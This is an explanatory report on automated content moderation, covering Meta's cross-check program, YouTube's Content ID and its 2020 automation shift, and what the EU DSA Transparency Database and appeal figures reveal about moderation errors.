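Andy Stone, the company's spokesman, said that cross-check added a step for content that might require more understanding. But Jeff Horwitz, who wrote the Journal's article, told NPR that the point was to "never publicly tangle with anyone who is influential enough to do you harm", according to KQED's *The Facebook Papers*.

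In one case, the Journal reported, the Brazilian soccer star Neymar posted intimate images of another person without that person's consent. The post stayed up for more than a day and was viewed 56 million times. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog of reviews. It normally disables an account for such a post, but Neymar's remained active after the case went "to leadership", The Independent reported. Meta later confirmed to the board that it had removed the content and imposed no other penalty.

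The board had first heard of cross-check while reviewing Donald Trump's suspension. Meta had not mentioned the program when it referred that case, and described it only after the board asked whether Trump's account had received different treatment. After the Journal's articles, Meta asked the board for advice on how to choose accounts for the program and how to run it (Clegg, 2021, *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System*).

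About 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages and groups, were on the lists in October 2021. The board never learned who they were. After an almost five-month wait, Meta gave it a list without names, citing users' privacy. For some Instagram accounts, the board learned only that they existed.

Meta did explain how accounts got on the lists. A dedicated team made sure government officials were included. Businesses could qualify based on their spending or the revenue they generated. Meta had no comparable system for finding journalists and human rights defenders and relied on staff who knew the country. It also considered how senior an executive would have to deal with a mistake, and its highest sensitivity level covered mistakes that might reach the chief executive.

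The lists favored rich countries. The United States and Canada had 9 percent of Facebook's monthly users but 20 percent of the listed entities and 42 percent of the posts reviewed through the lists. Meta earned about three times as much per person in those two countries as in Europe and 12 times as much as in Asia and the Pacific.

### What happened while posts waited

Meta added the ranker in 2021 so that posts by unlisted users could also get an extra review. The board's figures from 2022 show that the two routes worked very differently when reviewers were busy.

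| | Review because of a list | Review because of the ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Which posts qualify | Any flagged post by a listed account | Flagged posts that software rates as high priority |
| If no reviewer is free | The post stays up until someone reviews it | Meta applies the original penalty after two to four days |
| Original decisions reversed | 30% to 90%, depending on the period | About 70% to 80% |

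If a listed politician and an unlisted bus driver both post a video quoting the same insults, and a classifier flags both, Meta may remove the driver's video immediately. The politician's video stays up, and Meta may review it up to five times before acting against it. Any reviewer can end the process by finding that the video breaks no rule, but only the specialist team or someone above it can order the video's removal.

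A final decision on a listed account's post took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Meta told the board that most views come when a post is fresh, so a post removed after 12 days has already had most of its views.

The ranker selects likely mistakes, so its reversal rate of 70 to 80 percent doesn't apply to all of Meta's removals. But while a shortage of reviewers protected listed users, Meta eventually penalized other users' selected posts even if no one had reviewed them. If those posts resembled the ones that reviewers did check, the same share of the penalties would have been mistakes. The real share was probably lower, since reviewers get to the highest priorities first, but the board thought it highly likely that Meta was wrongly penalizing a significant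 number of posts.

A high reversal rate also doesn't prove that the extra reviews were accurate, because reviewers afraid of angering powerful users could reverse removals just by leaving everything up. Meta gave the board no evidence that it checked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

### The board's recommendations and Meta's changes

In its December 2022 opinion, the board accepted that a company that makes so many decisions needs some way to catch mistakes, but found that cross-check mainly served Meta's business interests. Meta had chosen a goal for the program that favored the people on its lists. It told the board that it generally considered avoiding wrongful removals of cross-checked posts more important than limiting views of harmful ones, because of "the perception of censorship".

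Among its 32 recommendations, the board asked Meta to:

- review posts that matter for human rights separately from those of business partners
- publish the criteria for inclusion and let users apply
- hide or remove the most serious suspected violations while they await review
- hire enough reviewers to end the backlog
- mark the accounts of politicians, business partners and certain other protected users

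In March 2023, Meta said it would fully adopt 11 recommendations and partly adopt 15. It rejected five and was still considering one. It promised to eliminate the backlog on the lists, separate commercial from public-interest accounts where possible, and look for reviewers who knew the relevant language and region. It also said it already removed some extremely serious content before the extra review. Meta made another promise about appeals to the Oversight Board, which had not been possible for about a third of cross-checked content in mid-2022, according to the board's *Meta’s cross-check program*.

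Meta kept technical corrections but added more controls. It gave the example of reputable publishers that its spam classifier wrongly flags because they post so often. An exemption makes sense in that case, since the mistake is predictable and reviewing every article by hand would waste time. But exemptions can accumulate. Meta acknowledged that different teams had previously given the same account different exemptions, which together shielded it from many penalties.

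Meta refused to mark protected accounts because this might make them targets for attackers or encourage their owners to abuse the protection. The argument about attackers is persuasive for dissidents, but the board had wanted to let them choose whether to be marked. It is much weaker for heads of government and large advertisers, who are already easy to find. Meta also declined to publish how many views harmful posts received while awaiting review, which would have been the most direct measure of how much the program harms other users.

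### Fewer automatic removals from January 2025

Cross-check corrects individual moderation decisions. In January 2025, Meta also changed how its classifiers make those decisions. Mark Zuckerberg announced that automatic filters would focus on illegal content and severe violations, and that Meta would wait for a user's report before acting on less serious ones. The filters would also "require much higher confidence before taking down content", as Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes him. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said that scanning for every violation had led to "too many mistakes and too much content being censored".

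A higher threshold still lets the classifier act on its own when its confidence score is very high. If it has to wait for a report, it can't act until a user reports the post, however high the score, so users decide which cases get started. This may work on a public page where the target of an insult can see it, but in a private group whose members enjoy the insult, possibly nobody will report it.

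Meta removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, and acted on 5.1 million for bullying or harassment, down from 7.9 million, according to eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved. In its next report, Meta put the reduction at more than 75 percent, according to The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*.

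SMEX, a digital rights organization, objected that Meta was making fewer mistakes partly because it was removing less. Removing fewer posts reduces mistakes even if accuracy stays the same. A company that removes 1,000 posts and gets 10 percent wrong makes 100 mistakes, but if it removes only 500 at the same error rate, it makes 50. To tell whether Meta's judgment had improved, outsiders would need to compare its precision, the share of removals that were correct, before and after the change. They can't, because Meta's first published global figure is for the third quarter of 2025, after the change.

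That first figure was more than 90 percent for Facebook and more than 87 percent for Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By mid-2026 Instagram's figure had risen to about 92 percent, while Facebook's had hardly changed. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

According to Meta's *Precision*, the company estimates precision by having people re-examine a sample of the content it has acted on, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to settle disagreements. The result is an average that probably reflects mostly spam. Meta acted on 366 million pieces of spam in the first quarter of 2025, more than 100 times the number of hateful conduct posts. Even if half the hateful conduct removals had been wrong, the combined precision for spam, bullying and hateful conduct would have fallen by less than half a percentage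 point. A figure of 91 percent is therefore very weak evidence of how well Meta distinguishes hatred from a joke or a quotation.

Facebook had more violent content, bullying and harassment in the first quarter of 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta acknowledged in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that its efforts to reduce mistakes had increased violent and graphic content on Facebook. This is the trade-off in the threshold table, and Meta said it had since taken steps to limit the increase.

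The later trend is harder to interpret. Violent and graphic content rose to 0.19–0.20 percent of Facebook views in the third quarter of 2025, an increase Meta attributed largely to new labeling practices. It fell to 0.15–0.16 percent in the fourth quarter, after Meta adjusted its detection software. By the second quarter of 2026 it was back up to 0.20–0.21 percent, which Meta attributed to world events. These explanations are plausible, but outsiders can't check them without the labeled samples.

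Social Media Today complained, accurately, that Meta was choosing to let through posts its systems could detect. Meta would reply that the same systems had been removing too many harmless posts. The people who set the thresholds made the choice, and the classifiers had less discretion afterwards.

### Wrongful suspensions

The January 2025 changes did not prevent mistaken account bans. During 2025, many Facebook and Instagram users reported that Meta had wrongly banned them. A ban harms the user far more than the removal of one post, and it can stay in place after the rule behind it is gone. In December, Meta said it was reviewing accounts banned under its dangerous organizations policy, partly to make sure it wasn't still enforcing policies that no longer existed.

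The Oversight Board ruled on Trump's suspension in 2021, but did not begin reviewing Meta's general approach to disabling accounts until the second half of 2025. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* said the review would make decisions to disable accounts more transparent.

More mistakes followed during the 2026 elections. On October 17, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, in the middle of a national day of action. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* that the account was down for about 90 minutes and that its administrators couldn't get back in for several hours. Stone first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said that security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and that automated protections had wrongly taken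 the account down.

Under either explanation, the software was reacting to the account's behavior rather than the content of its posts. Protest organizers post most on the day of the protest, so a system that treats sudden activity as suspicious is likely to suspend them by mistake when a suspension does the most damage.

Meta also blamed errors in its systems for restrictions on a US Senate candidate in Florida and on President Lula's campaign in Brazil. Lula's campaign accused the company of favoring Flávio Bolsonaro. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported internal messages in which staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had faced restrictions that Bolsonaro's had not. Electoral prosecutors argued that Meta's technical explanation was undermined because the errors differed by candidate. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally, and Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfair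 treatment too. Unequal errors show that the safeguards failed, but not that anyone at Meta intended the result.

In an October 20 statement on the American and Brazilian cases, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) said Meta's safeguards should have caught the No Kings mistake and asked why the accounts were not in cross-check, according to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026). They also said Meta should have sent the restrictions on advertising accounts linked to Lula to specialist reviewers. Cross-check covers penalties against accounts as well as posts, so if No Kings had been on one of its lists, a person should have looked at the case before the suspension took effect.

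Meta told Brazil's electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. The restriction takes effect before the review, whereas in cross-check the review comes first. A two-hour deadline would not have guaranteed No Kings a faster restoration, since its account was visible again after 90 minutes.

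## YouTube's removals: copyright matching and the 2020 cut in human review

Meta's staff decide what its software may do with a post that seems to break the rules. In copyright cases, YouTube leaves that decision to the copyright owner, who makes it before anyone uploads a matching video. YouTube enforces its own rules, on matters such as violence and spam, with classifiers and reviewers, much as Meta does. In spring 2020 it suddenly had far fewer reviewers available, and the results are some of the best evidence of how much reviewers contribute.

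### How a copyright claim works

YouTube launched its copyright matching system, Content ID, in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion, as Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026) recount in *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a preliminary draft. Only copyright owners that YouTube has approved can use the system, mainly film studios, record labels and the societies that collect royalties. A claim comes about in four steps:

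1. The owner gives YouTube a reference file, such as a recording of a song, and states in which countries it holds the rights.
2. The owner chooses what will happen to matching videos. It can block them, monetize them (leave them up and take the advertising revenue) or just track their viewing figures. The choice can differ by country.
3. YouTube turns the file into a digital fingerprint and compares uploaded videos with it.
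4. If a video matches, the claim and the owner's chosen outcome normally take effect without anyone looking at the video.

Owners can also set how long a match must be before it counts, and send doubtful matches to their own staff, according to YouTube's *Best practices for references*. Suppose a record label asks for the revenue from any video that contains at least 20 seconds of a song. Content ID would claim a wedding film with 45 seconds of the song but would not claim a clip with 15. The software measures the overlap and applies the label's rule. The arrangement resembles the Dutch speeding cameras, except that a private company sets the limit and collects the revenue.

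The software still has some room for judgment, because it has to decide whether two sounds are the same. It looks first for the same recording and then for the same melody, so a cover version can match too. YouTube's copyright transparency report explains that uncertain matches wait in a queue until a person approves them. YouTube overrides the owner's choice in one case, blocking any Short between one and three minutes long that has an active claim, according to its *Learn about Content ID claims*.

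TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that the number of claims rose 14 percent from the year before. Only 4,454 copyright owners used the system, so the average owner made about 560,000 claims, far too many to check by hand. Owners chose to monetize more than 90 percent of claims, so most claims redirected money and left the video up. YouTube reported that software made 99.63 percent of claims in the second half of 2023, and owners' staff made the rest manually.

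### Who judges a dispute

An uploader who disputes a claim is asking the claimant to reconsider. YouTube points out that it is "not a court of law" and can't determine who owns a song or whether somebody has a license. The process has up to three rounds:

1. **Dispute:** the claimant has 30 days to release the claim or reinstate it. If it doesn't answer, the claim lapses.
2. **Appeal:** the claimant has seven days to release the claim or file a legal removal request. A valid request takes the video down and puts a copyright strike on the channel, unless the uploader backs out in time.
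3. **Counter notification:** the uploader formally asks for the video back. The claimant then has ten business days to show that it has gone to court, or YouTube restores the video.

YouTube holds the video's advertising revenue during the dispute and appeal and pays it to whoever wins. It also influences the last round, because it checks that a counter notification is complete and that it explains the uploader's rights before forwarding it to the claimant. In the second half of 2023, YouTube forwarded about 21 percent of counter notifications.

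In 2025, only about one in 234,000 Content ID claims (10,698 in total) reached that stage, and fewer than 1 percent of those led to a lawsuit.

### A correct match and a lawful use

American law allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission, for purposes such as criticism, teaching and parody. This exception, called fair use, depends partly on why somebody used the work, which a fingerprint doesn't record.

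The Engelberg Center (2020), which studies technology and innovation at New York University's law school, ran into this problem with a video of its 2019 panel on how to prove in court that one song copies another. The speakers were the musicologists from opposite sides of the "Blurred Lines" case, in which Marvin Gaye's estate accused Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams of copying one of his songs. They played short clips to explain their analysis, and YouTube's system matched the clips to the songs. The center disputed the resulting copyright claims, arguing that the clips were fair use, but Universal Music Group rejected the dispute for several songs.

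Four claims remained, and three strikes could end the account. The center couldn't find out whether losing an appeal would bring one strike or four, and colleagues feared that a mistake could remove the law school's whole presence from YouTube. Instead of appealing, the center contacted YouTube privately, and some weeks later it learned that the claims were gone.

No court ruled on the video, but there is a strong case that using short clips in a lecture about music copyright is fair use. The matches were correct, so better matching would not have helped. The failure came when the claimant rejected the center's explanation.

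### What a low dispute rate shows

Uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims in 2025, or 0.51 percent of the total, and won 67 percent of those disputes. Those who went on to appeal won 75 percent of the time. YouTube has presented similar figures as evidence that disputes are rare and that its process gives uploaders "real recourse".

The low dispute rate is some evidence that most claims are correct, because people who upload a hit song have little to dispute. But people with a good case may also not dispute a claim. Some don't know that they can, as Techdirt's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report Shows The Absurd Volume Of Copyright Claims* (2021) suggests. Others fear a strike, or earn nothing from the video and so lose nothing when a label takes its revenue. In the second half of 2023, uploaders appealed only 6 percent of the disputes they had lost.

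The high success rate is just as hard to interpret, because an uploader also wins when the claimant doesn't reply. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a study of 29 disputed claims in which owners released 8 and let the other 21 lapse. Uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes in 2025, but some of the claims they disputed may have been valid, and an unknown number of wrongful claims went undisputed.

YouTube also notes that uploaders dispute manual claims more than twice as often as automatic ones, 0.97 percent against 0.42 percent. Manual claims are harder cases, because owners make them on videos that the software missed, which often use a work only briefly or in altered form. The higher dispute rate therefore doesn't show that the software is more accurate than people.

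Arnórsson and colleagues ran a better test by uploading music whose legal status was already known. They found the matching generally accurate, but Content ID still flagged nearly half of the uploads it should have left alone, often because owners had supplied incomplete or unverified information about their rights. YouTube doesn't ask owners when a copyright expires, so a claim can remain in place after the copyright has ended. Content ID also protected major labels better, flagging about 90 percent of the works they represented and roughly 50 percent of the others.

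That result is compatible with a low overall share of wrongful claims. Suppose 10,000 videos contain music that somebody may rightly claim and 100 contain music that nobody owns. If Content ID claims 8,000 videos in the first group and 50 in the second, only 0.6 percent of its claims are wrong, but half of the people who used free music receive a wrongful claim.

A single bad reference file can also cause many wrongful claims. A news channel once uploaded NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover as its own, and Content ID then made claims against everyone else who used the footage, including NASA. YouTube has a team that looks for such files, and removing one releases every claim based on it.

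Owners without access to Content ID can request removals through a public web form. YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6 percent of these requests in 2025 to be probable false claims of ownership, but they don't catch every false claim. In October 2026, YouTube took down the musician Samantha Shokin's five-year-old recording of a Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns, after a company named Media Nov Records claimed it. YouTube also put a strike on Shokin's channel, which suggests that the company filed a removal request rather than a Content ID claim. YouTube rejected both of her appeals, and Media Nov dropped the claim within minutes of an email from the news site 404 Media, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026).

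### Fewer reviewers in spring 2020

Under YouTube's other rules, classifiers usually flagged suspicious videos and people judged them. Software automatically removed spam and new copies of videos that reviewers had already rejected. Reviewers assessed most other flagged videos, such as those suspected of hate speech.

In *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), YouTube explained that when the pandemic kept reviewers at home, it could either limit removals to what the remaining reviewers could handle or let its software remove more videos without review. Meta faces much the same trade-off with its thresholds. YouTube chose to rely on the software and, for violent extremism and child safety, deliberately accepted lower accuracy.

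The table compares the first quarter of 2020, which was mostly before the change, with the second. The first-quarter total comes from YouTube's enforcement report for that quarter. The other figures are also YouTube's, as reported in Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

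| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removed for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The number of appeals doubled mainly because the number of removals nearly doubled; uploaders appealed just under 3 percent of removals in both quarters. More importantly, appeals succeeded twice as often. There were 159,000 more appeals and 120,000 more reinstatements than in the first quarter. If the older kind of removal continued as before, about three quarters of the additional appeals succeeded.

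This doesn't mean that half of all 11.4 million removals were mistakes, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. The true number of mistakes was still probably well above 161,000, though the figures don't show how far above. Nobody examined most of the other removals, and uploaders had less reason to appeal because YouTube had largely stopped giving strikes for videos that no person had reviewed.

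YouTube's reviewers had been doing more than confirming what the software found. YouTube wrote that in a normal quarter they cleared millions of videos that its systems had flagged. The public statistics largely hid this work because they recorded who first flagged a removed video, not who decided to remove it. Software's share of those first flags rose only from 87 percent in the second quarter of 2019 to about 95 percent a year later. Reviewers had most of the discretion over difficult cases in 2019, and YouTube handed much of it to the classifiers in spring 2020.

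Comparing removals before and after the change is a seriously flawed way to measure the effect of reducing human review, because YouTube also decided to remove more doubtful videos at the same time. Both changes caused additional mistakes, and the totals don't show how many came from each. What people uploaded and watched may also have changed during lockdown.

In August 2020, YouTube said that as reviewers became able to return, it was assigning them to the areas where they would have the most impact. It said it needed them because their decisions train the classifiers and because they catch mistakes by the software, which was in some cases less accurate than they were. More than six years later, the 2020 figures are weak evidence of how accurate YouTube's classifiers are now. YouTube has had years to retrain or replace the models, and the error rate also depended on how much uncertainty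 it was willing to accept in an emergency.

### Terminated channels and quick rejections

YouTube terminated about 12 million channels between January and September 2025, most of them for spam, according to *YouTube responds to AI concerns as 12 million channels terminated in 2025*. The argument over human review returned that fall, when many creators said automated systems had wrongly terminated their channels. One was the animator Nani Josh, who had more than 650,000 subscribers and lost the channel over alleged spam or scams.

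YouTube allows one appeal per termination. On November 8, its support account told a creator that "appeals are manually reviewed", but other creators reported rejections within minutes, according to PPC Land's *YouTube CEO defends AI moderation as creators lose channels overnight*. A person could recognize obvious spam and send a standard rejection that quickly, but probably couldn't carefully review a channel with years of videos. Search Engine Journal reported that some channels were restored only after their owners attracted attention on X or Reddit.

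YouTube then had staff re-examine hundreds of complaints from social media. On November 13, it announced that it had upheld the vast majority of the channel terminations, reversed only a handful and found no bugs (PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals* gives a full account). Many of the channels had mass-uploaded automatically generated videos or copied other people's work. This is reasonable evidence against a general breakdown, though YouTube was checking its own decisions and chose which complaints to examine.

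YouTube says it reverses a small share of terminations on appeal, but it has not published the figure. With 12 million terminations, as with Meta's daily enforcement attempts, even a low error rate would mean many mistakes. One mistaken termination can also lead to others, because YouTube uses software and people to find and terminate the owner's other channels.

YouTube has since softened some of the consequences of channel termination. In October 2025 it began letting some creators ask for a new channel a year after losing the old one. A year later it started testing a warning period for certain spam violations, as Oberoi (2026) reports in *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank*. Eligible creators get 30 days to fix or remove the offending videos, or they can delete every video and keep their subscribers. Unlike an appeal, this lets them prevent the termination. But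 if their videos broke no rule, creators who delete them to save the channel are removing work that should have stayed up.

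## What the European Union's database shows about automated moderation

YouTube's statistics from 2020 showed who first flagged a removed video, but not who decided to remove it. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) now requires platforms to declare both in a statement of reasons whenever they remove, demote or otherwise restrict a post or account. Platforms send copies to the public *DSA Transparency Database*, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened on September 25, 2023. In September 2026, its home page showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms in the previous 180 days.

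### Two fields on automation

A statement has to name the restriction, the facts behind it and the law or term of service that the user allegedly broke. Two fields cover the use of software, as Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, explain:

- **Automated detection** is "yes" if software found the item and "no" if it didn't.
- **Automated decision** is "not automated", "partially automated" or "fully automated".

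If a classifier flags the bus driver's video and the system deletes it without human review, the platform should enter "yes" for automated detection and "fully automated" for the decision. If a reviewer decides to delete the video after the classifier flags it, the platform should enter "yes" and "not automated". The middle value, "partially", is harder to interpret. A presentation at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, shows a sample record of a post disabled for violence, with "no" for detection and "partially" for the decision. Software did something after a person found the post, but the record doesn't show what.

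### Why the total says little about speech

Kaushal and colleagues examined 131 million statements filed over ten days in November 2023 by shops, app stores and travel sites as well as social media platforms. Google Shopping filed 52.2 percent of them, TikTok 17.1 percent, Amazon 10.8 percent, Facebook 9.8 percent and X 0.03 percent.

Google Shopping's most common reason, given in 37 percent of its cases, was a promotional overlay on an image. For example, Google may withdraw a listing because the merchant put "20% off" across a photograph of a kettle, and the resulting statement counts as much as one about a deleted political speech. Multiplying 37 percent by Google Shopping's share of the sample suggests that nearly one in five statements in the sample concerned such an overlay.

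The overall automation rate can change even if no platform changes how it moderates speech. Suppose a shopping site files 520 of 1,000 statements, all fully automated, and social platforms file the other 480, of which 120 are fully automated. The overall rate is 64 percent. If the shopping site then removes half as many listings, and so files 260 statements, the overall rate falls to 51 percent (380 of 740), while the rate for social platforms stays at 25 percent.

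In September 2026 the database's home page listed 43 percent of decisions as fully automated, a figure that mostly reflects moderation of commerce. Unsafe products and missing consumer information were among the three most common types of violation. Google Shopping removes hundreds of millions of listings a month, according to *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a website that recompiles the data.

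Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, excluded shops and analyzed 439 million statements that eight social platforms filed between September 2023 and January 2024. They found that the platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically. The platforms applied 99 percent of all decisions across the EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area, rather than in particular countries. Automated decisions also tended to be faster. When TikTok detected content manually in France, the median decision took more than 30 days.

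With shops excluded, TikTok filed 235 million of the remaining 439 million statements, so "most decisions" on social media largely means most decisions at TikTok. Excluding shops also leaves some commercial content in the count. In the second half of 2025, about 94 percent of YouTube's statements concerned advertisements rather than users' videos.

### What each platform calls automated

Platforms must also publish summary reports on their moderation. These reports used to differ in format and in the period they covered, so the Commission prescribed common templates, and the first harmonized reports came out in February 2026. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares these reports with the 630 million statements that eight social platforms filed for the same period, July to December 2025. The table shows the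 five platforms whose practices differ most clearly.

| Platform | Statements filed | Decisions, according to the statements | Automation, according to its own report |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 169 million | 91% fully automated | Similar |
| Pinterest | 169 million | 99% partially automated | Very high levels of wholly automated decisions |
| Facebook | 184 million | None fully automated | Extensive |
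| Instagram | 53 million | None fully automated | Extensive |
| X | 0.2 million | Almost none automated | Includes accuracy figures for automated systems |

According to Social Media Today, a newer TikTok report shows that the company removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them automatically, without human review. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

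The Commission has not defined "partially" precisely enough for platforms to use the word in the same way. Much of the difference between TikTok and Facebook in the table comes from this inconsistency, so the table does not show that TikTok automates nine tenths of its decisions while Facebook automates none.

Meta seems to apply the label "partially automated" to decisions that software makes alone. When Trujillo and colleagues counted partially automated decisions as automated, Facebook's statements in the database came close to its own report, which counts decisions made solely by automated means. Meta may use the label because people set the confidence thresholds and can review a removal later, but by that standard hardly any decision on any platform would be fully automated.

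Pinterest may mean something else by "partially automated". Its statements usually combine detection by people with a partially automated decision, and the median decision came 372 days after the item was posted. It also filed about two statements for every monthly user in the EU. This would fit a system where a person judges one image and software then removes every old copy of it. If so, the database records one person's decision as thousands of partially automated ones. This is only a guess, because Pinterest's own report suggests otherwise.

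X's entries are the least believable. X reports that it made practically every decision without automation and on the day the user posted the item, and it labels nearly all of the items "synthetic media", the category for artificially generated content. Trujillo and colleagues call the timing implausible. X also files statements only about illegal content, although the law requires them for breaches of a platform's terms too. Its report lists 20.9 million actions it took on its own initiative under those terms, but the database contains none of them.

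The gap also appeared in earlier data. Papaevangelou and Votta write that *The DSA Transparency Database*, a study of the first 100 days, found that X had filed 466,000 statements while reporting more than 2 million moderation actions. For users' videos, YouTube reported 30 million own-initiative actions under its terms but filed about 170,000 matching statements. Snapchat reported 19.8 million actions and filed 0.7 million statements.

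Trujillo and colleagues rated X's database entries the worst of the eight platforms and its report among the best. They suspect that separate teams produce the two. That is plausible, since a company trying to hide 20 million decisions would be unlikely to publish the number elsewhere. Even so, a count of X's statements is nearly useless as a measure of how X moderates.

### Records without the post

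Even an accurate entry contains neither the post nor a link to it, and none of the eight platforms that Papaevangelou and Votta studied reported the language of the content. Some of these omissions are justified, because the database must exclude personal data and a link could identify the author. But without the post, outsiders can't tell whether a removed insult was an attack or a quotation, like the bus driver's.

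The written reasons seldom explain individual decisions. In the 2023 sample, Facebook cited a violation of "sections 3.2" of its terms in every statement about a breach of those terms. In 98.5 percent of its statements, TikTok described the facts of the case with the same standard sentence, saying only that the decision followed its own investigations.

The law requires a statement to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) notes that there is no benchmark for this, so platforms decide for themselves how much to explain. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) applied ten questions to the database's format and to 25 real statements, one per platform. One question was whether a reader could reconstruct the decision from the record, and nothing in the format made this possible. The study did not examine the statements as users receive them, which may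 contain more detail.

The European Commission has responded mainly by harmonizing the reports. Its *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* describes machine-readable templates, common reporting periods and a second round of reports in August 2026. The Commission also adjusted the database to match. These changes made it possible for Trujillo and colleagues to compare the data and expose contradictions that had been laborious to find by hand, but the changes did not remove those contradictions. All eight platforms still broke some of the instructions, and three reported the accuracy of their software by country when the rules required it by language.

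Trujillo and colleagues want the Commission to define "partially automated", make more fields compulsory and have software check reports before publication. The definition seems the most urgent, because a compulsory field is little use if two companies can give opposite answers about the same process.

The public database does not include the posts behind its statements. The act lets approved researchers request platforms' internal data, so they could in principle see those posts for a sample of statements.

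### Appeals and outside reviewers

The DSA also gives users the right to challenge decisions, first with the platform and then before an independent dispute body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms over two years, and that the platforms reversed 30 percent of them, or almost 50 million. This is a substantial remedy for the people concerned, but the reversal rate may not reflect how often unappealed decisions were wrong.

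Those are the great majority. At 3.8 billion statements every 180 days, platforms would file about 15 billion in two years, so users appealed something like 1 percent of decisions. (The filing rate has varied, and merchants may appeal more or less often than people who post videos, so this is only an order of magnitude.)

Some users may also be unable to appeal. The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's mechanism for challenging moderation decisions doesn't comply with the act, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* lists complaint handling among the duties that drew the most negative opinions in the independent audits the act requires.

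Dispute bodies are smaller but review cases from outside the company. In the first half of 2025, they reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026 and decided about 10,300, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

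| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Overturned after the center reviewed the content | 1,714 |
| Upheld after the center reviewed the content | 1,193 |
| Overturned by default, because the platform sent no content | 7,378 |

Users won 88 percent of the time if defaults are counted, but a default shows only that the platform failed to cooperate. The useful figure is the 59 percent that the center overturned after looking at the content. In one of these cases, Facebook had removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude even though the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The center recommended restoring it for adults only, and Meta did so.

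The center overturned 52 percent of the removals it reviewed, 63 percent of the decisions to leave up reported content, and 35 percent of the account suspensions. The suspension figure comes from fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible cases, because platforms rarely sent the post that had led to the suspension. The center's decisions don't bind the platforms, and it still lacks consistent data on how often they comply.

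The result for content left up matters because the database has no entry for it. A platform files a statement when it restricts something, not when it decides to do nothing, though that too is a use of discretion. Of the 1,433 such decisions on hate speech that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed, it disagreed with 70 percent. (People and organizations chose which posts to bring, so the rate for all reported hate speech is probably lower.)

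### How wrong the decisions could be

The number of reversals does not give an error rate for removals. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, users appeal 5 of the removals, and the platform reverses 2. Even if it judges all 5 appeals correctly, the reversals don't show how many of the other 995 removals were mistaken.

At least 2 of the 1,000 removals were wrong, and at least 3 were right. Nobody has checked the other 995. From the appeals alone, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.2 percent, if all the unchecked removals were correct, to 99.7 percent, if they were all mistakes.

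Neither extreme is likely, but narrowing the range takes an assumption about who appeals. If people whose posts broke no rule were just as likely to appeal as everyone else, the five appeals would be a fair sample, and 40 percent of all removals would be wrong. People with a good case probably appeal more often. If they are 10 times as likely to do so, their 2 appeals stand for a tenth as many removals as the same number of hopeless appeals would:

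(2 ÷ 10) ÷ (2 ÷ 10 + 3) = 0.0625

| Users with a good case are | Estimated wrongful removals per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| as likely to appeal as others | 400 |
| 10 times as likely | about 63 |
| 100 times as likely | about 7 |

The platform reverses 40 percent of appeals in every row. Comparing platforms by their reversal rates is risky because the rate depends partly on which users appeal. A company that makes appealing tedious may hear only from people with excellent cases, and so reverse a larger share of appeals than a competitor that moderates carelessly but has an easy form.

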